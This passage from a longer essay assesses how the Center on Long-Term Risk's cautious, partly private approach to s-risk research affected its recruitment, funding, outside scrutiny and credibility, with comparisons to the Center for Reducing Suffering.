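The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) thought that caution was slowing its growth. In its 2022 review, it said that it was careful in how it communicated about s-risks, "so our outreach tools are limited". It called its community's growth modest and expected that growth to "stagnate at its current low rate" without mass outreach to effective altruists through means such as talks, podcasts and online content.

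The table shows how many people the Center on Long-Term Risk's programmes reached. The 2021 figures come from its review for that year, and the later figures come from its 2022 and 2025 reviews, Clifton, and the forum wiki's entry *Center on Long-Term Risk*.

| Year | Introductory courses | Summer fellows | Other contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Two, with about 15 people each | 14 | Over 70 calls and meetings |
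| 2022 | Two, with 7 people each | 9 | Over 150 calls and meetings, and a retreat for 33 people |
| 2023 | None reported | 10 | Career calls |
| 2025 | One, size not reported | 4 | Career calls |
| 2026 | Two, sizes not reported | 8 | 15 people mentored through an outside programme |

Between 2021 and 2022, the number of people on the introductory courses fell by about half and the number of fellows by about a third, while calls and meetings more than doubled. Caution probably didn't cause any of these changes. EAF's communication guidelines had applied since 2019, so they could have kept numbers low every year but can't explain a sudden fall. At the end of 2021, CLR was also considering increasing its public communication.

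The size of a programme also depends on how many places CLR offers. In 2025 the fellowship received a record number of applications, but CLR chose to take only four people, the smallest group in the table, so that it could mentor them well and keep its standards high.

Caution may have done more harm indirectly, by making recruitment depend on staff time. A recorded talk takes the same staff time whether ten people watch it or a thousand, but each additional call takes more. CLR thought that perhaps five to ten of the 150 or so people it spoke to in 2022 could become really valuable members of its community. At that rate, it would need 300 to 600 conversations to find 20 such people. Wider publicity would have reached more people for the same effort, though a smaller proportion of them might have been suitable.

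CLR did not have enough staff for this approach. In 2022 it wanted to run more events and produce more resources for people interested in s-risks, but could not spare anyone. It also had a funding shortfall, which it attributed only to "recent events". It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. The people who ran its community programmes then left, and Clifton wrote that uncertainty about funding had delayed hiring a replacement. He gave these reasons for slow progress in 2023 and did not mention caution. More staff left in 2024 and 2025. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and one of his two successors left that August.

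Restraint might have contributed to the shortage of money, since donors like to see the work they fund. But CLR also relied heavily on one funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and warned at the end of 2021 that it might face serious difficulties without that support. EAF had expected careful communication to attract major funders, so restraint could have raised or lowered CLR's income.

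CLR also trained people who then went to work elsewhere, and publicity would not have stopped them from leaving. Former fellows joined other organisations concerned with AI or the long-term future, including Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI because being inside a laboratory helped his work on AI forecasting. CLR counts the fellows' careers as a benefit of the programme, and some of these people may still reduce s-risks.

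The natural audience for s-risk research is small. When the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) suggested reasons to donate to it in 2022, the first was that donors might find both suffering-focused ethics and concern for the long-term future compelling. Few people hold both views, and fewer still want to spend years studying suffering. CLR's *CLR Fundamentals Program* (2026), which describes an online course that began in November, adds that some familiarity with debates about AI will help.

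The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) provides a rough test of what more publicity could achieve. *CRS Fundraiser 2024* (2024) reports that the group distributed thousands of its books that year, including 250 copies of Baumann's at one London conference, and ran its first fellowship on s-risks. Its *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2026) offered about 50 to 60 places on a free six-week course. That is more than CLR's introductory courses had in 2021 and 2022 combined, though the CRS course was mainly about ethics.

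The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) remains small despite this publicity. In November 2025 it had seven people, many of them part-time, equivalent to about five full-time staff. A year later, its *Essay contest*, a page that collects the group's announcements, put the figure at about three. CRS was trying to raise $100,000 to hire one or two researchers. Publicity also takes staff time, and CRS had to postpone a video course on s-risks from 2024 to 2025.

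However, CRS had far less money than CLR. CLR budgeted about $3.1 million for 2022, roughly 25 times CRS's usual annual spending of about $125,000. CRS kept its costs that low partly because Baumann did not need a regular salary. Its experience suggests that a small budget can pay for distributing many books, but gives little sign that many potential researchers or donors would get involved once they heard about s-risks.

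The two groups also help each other recruit, so they are not independent tests of how restraint affects recruitment. CLR sends people with broader interests to CRS's introductory fellowship, and CRS hoped the fellowship's graduates would be better prepared for CLR's programmes. CLR could stay quiet partly because CRS was publicising the subject. That publicity probably spared newcomers some of the confusion that secrecy has caused in biosecurity.

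More recently, CLR has found a way to recruit without publicising s-risks much. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* reports that most of the researchers CLR hired over the previous four years had first been fellows. Niels Warncke, who now leads CLR's experimental work, had never seriously engaged with s-risks before the fellowship. Daniel Tan used his fellowship to develop what became inoculation prompting, and then joined the staff. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) invited applications from people who knew little about CLR's work on s-risks but wanted to do experiments on language models.

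CLR did not say why applications reached a record in 2025. Its published research on AI personas may have helped, but interest in AI safety was also growing.

When a reader of his 2023 review pointed out that entry-level programmes already seemed to attract plenty of good candidates, Clifton replied that talent and funding both limited the field. If the reader was right, people experienced enough to work without much supervision were scarcer. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now looks for such people directly through its *Research Affiliates Program* (2026), which offers one-year paid contracts to researchers who choose their own projects. Four people, including Faville, joined between June and November 2026, and CLR wanted more. General publicity would do little to fill these posts quickly, because applicants need a developed view of how their research would reduce s-risks.

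### Scrutiny

In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) admitted that it had no systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers", and called this "not ideal". It had planned to fix this that year but lacked the staff, and it thought its "idiosyncratic priorities" made evaluation difficult anyway. It did not give secrecy as a reason. CLR judged that it had made progress "as far as we can tell", and acknowledged that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not yet reliable enough to act on.

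Few outsiders can judge whether CLR's research serves its purpose. By 2022 CLR was getting feedback by submitting papers to journals and conferences and by showing drafts to relevant researchers. A paper by DiGiovanni and Clifton on commitment games, for example, was due to appear at the 2023 meeting of AAAI, a major AI conference. Conference reviewers can check that a proof is correct and the result is new. Even if CLR published everything, they would have no reason to ask whether the work will reduce suffering in the far future, or whether the authors should have worked on something else.

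Restraint made evaluation harder in 2022, as the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) acknowledged in its review's footnote about salience. In the same review, CLR asked donors for at least $750,000. It told them that Clifton's group had made significant progress and CLR's other researchers moderate progress, but most donors had no way to check either claim.

CLR relied on hand-picked readers to review its unpublished work. This has advantages. A specialist who agrees to comment on a draft will probably read it closely, can see material too sensitive to publish, and may notice a hazard before it spreads. In 2022, for example, advice from alignment researchers led CLR to change some of its priorities.

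Whether private review finds more mistakes than publication depends partly on how many people would read the published paper. Suppose a paper contains a subtle flaw, and each careful member of the public has a 2% chance of noticing it. If 200 people read the paper and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices the flaw is

1 − 0.98^200,

or about 98%. Five chosen experts, each with a 20% chance, would find it 67% of the time. But if only ten members of the public read the paper carefully, they would find the flaw just 18% of the time, and private review would be much better. With these invented numbers, publication needs about 56 careful readers to do as well as the five experts.

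This calculation makes private review look better than it is, because chosen experts are likely to miss the same things. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tends to choose reviewers who already work on related problems. It also recruits for caution, listing "a cautious approach to potential information hazards" among the qualities it wanted in its 2026 fellows. That makes sense for a group that handles sensitive research, but it makes people who think the field is too secretive less likely to join and criticise it from inside. People who think the whole project is misguided are also unlikely to receive a draft.

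Outside researchers privately gave CLR some positive feedback on drafts of its 2022 series of posts on AI conflict, but few people engaged with the series after CLR published it. These researchers may have been right about its quality, though their feedback did not predict how much interest the wider field would take.

Private criticism is also easy to lose. In 2021 Vojta Kovařík published a post formalising objections to surrogate goals, having done most of the work during a trial period at CLR. Anyone can read and try to answer those objections. If he had only sent them to colleagues, a later researcher might have taken months to rediscover them, and outsiders could not have known whether CLR had considered them.

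The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies when attempts to reduce s-risks would backfire. Much of this research is still private, and it is where a lack of scrutiny could do the most damage. CLR warned in 2025 that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and said it was using this research to decide whether its own proposals would help or make things worse. A mistake could therefore lead CLR to increase the risks it wants to reduce, and a small group already committed to a proposal may not be the best judge of its dangers.

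CRS's work on ethics gives some idea of what a more public debate can look like. Its researchers have published replies to papers by the philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and Johan Gustafsson, who criticise views that give special weight to suffering, so readers can compare the arguments on both sides. But Chappell and Gustafsson were discussing general ethical views that other philosophers also defend, and they might have written the same papers even if CRS had never published anything. Publishing research allows others to criticise it, but they also have to find the subject worth criticising.

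### Credibility

CLR's 2022 appeal included a testimonial from Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky works. Soares was glad that someone was doing CLR's job, and thought CLR seemed to "occasionally make small amounts of legible-to-me progress". Soares would have endorsed CLR more strongly if it had spent less effort on what looked like "obvious dead-ends". But nobody else was even trying to do the job, and Soares considered any progress laudable.

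Soares's complaint about dead ends was about the quality of CLR's research, and Soares must have known something about that research to make the complaint. The word "legible" might suggest that secrecy was part of the problem, since Soares could not give CLR credit for unseen papers. But if CLR had published more, other people might have reached the same unflattering conclusion.

Kokotajlo and Michael Aird, who gave two of the other three testimonials, had both worked at CLR, Aird as a summer fellow in 2020. The third came from Lukas Finnveden of Open Philanthropy, who thought CLR had shown competence at producing new knowledge. CLR had asked people who knew a lot about its work, which is reasonable when much of that work is private. Donors who trusted these people could rely on their judgment, but donors who didn't know them had much less information to judge CLR by.

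Personal trust can still bring a lot of influence. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised its main funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, on grants. Partly on CLR's recommendation, the funder committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation and gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for a cooperative AI laboratory. At least one wealthy funder therefore took CLR seriously while much of its research was private.

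Secrecy also cannot explain why few people engaged with work that CLR did publish. Its 2022 series by Clifton, DiGiovanni and Samuel Martin discussed when technical work would help prevent conflict between advanced AI systems. This was CLR's main area of research, and the series appeared on two forums where much of its target audience could see it. CLR admitted that the series "didn't get much engagement".

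Another CLR project that year attracted far more outside interest than the series written for outsiders, although CLR had wanted it mainly to inform its own priorities. Tristan Cook modelled how likely a civilisation from Earth would be to meet "grabby" aliens, meaning aliens that expand through space and hold on to what they reach. The model received considerable attention on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. S. Jay Olson, who studies extraterrestrial civilisations, called Cook's report "fascinating and complete", and the economist Robin Hanson encouraged Cook to publish it academically.

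Both projects were public, so the difference must have had another cause. Perhaps readers enjoy reading about aliens more than about failed negotiations. Restraint could still have contributed if CLR had left out concrete examples that would have made the series more engaging, but CLR did not say that it had.

S-risk research had trouble attracting attention even before the field became cautious. EAF said that until 2018, people working on s-risks had collaborated little with those working on preventing extinction, and that its research had therefore received less engagement than it could have. Tomasik's essay, Althaus and Gloor's paper and Daniel's talk had been public for some time by then, so making ideas available had not been enough to interest the researchers EAF most wanted to reach.

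The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) turned to experiments in 2025 partly because it wanted a stronger reputation. In its plans for that year, it aimed to become known as a leader in one area of research relevant to s-risks. It explained that many promising technical measures would depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers, so it needed these groups to take it seriously.

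The change seems to have worked. By the end of 2025, CLR was reporting large interest in its research on AI personas, with follow-up studies by OpenAI and Anthropic. Its researchers have also collaborated with people at Anthropic and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. CLR's plan implies that its earlier work had not earned it the standing it wanted, though CLR did not say that private research had damaged its reputation.

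Other researchers can repeat an experiment on a language model without trusting CLR. These experiments also reveal little about how to threaten anyone, so CLR could become more credible without publishing its most sensitive work. But skill at experiments does not show that CLR is right about extortion between superintelligent systems, so an AI company that respects CLR's published research still has to decide how much to trust CLR's private reasoning about threats.

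Restraint can also damage trust when outsiders discover it. Knutsson's public attack on EAF's guidelines is the clearest example. EAF could have avoided much of that damage by being open about its rules, even if it kept other information private.

### Benefits to set against the costs

EAF expected careful communication to bring s-risk researchers closer to the rest of AI safety. Its 2019 workshops are the main evidence that this happened. Researchers at the May workshop rated its content 4.3 out of 5 on average and estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. EAF said that its three workshops that year had improved its priorities and helped it develop its research agenda. Several researchers who attended the workshops became more involved in work relevant to s-risks.

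These results are encouraging, but they rely on the participants' own estimates. People who give up two and a half days for a workshop probably expect to find it useful. The 33 people at CLR's 2022 retreat rated its value even higher, at about eight times that of their usual activities.

The success of the May workshop is hard to attribute to the communication guidelines. EAF had drafted them only two months earlier, but it had been trying to improve relations with other researchers for about four years, partly by visiting research groups and asking for feedback. EAF showed a kind of restraint by moving away from public moral advocacy, but it was also being open when it asked other people to criticise its work.

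Privacy may also have helped because EAF could show the workshop participants its unpublished papers. They could discuss rough or sensitive ideas without worrying about the public's reaction. Academics in many fields also share early drafts privately, but they usually publish them later.

CLR has since gained similar access while publishing more. It held its February 2026 workshop in private but released the resulting agenda two months later. Its collaborations with Anthropic and government researchers also came as it was publishing more of its experiments. In 2019, researchers from AI laboratories might still have stayed away if they had known EAF mainly for gloomy public arguments about whether humanity should survive. The workshops are therefore a stronger argument for a careful tone than for keeping research private.
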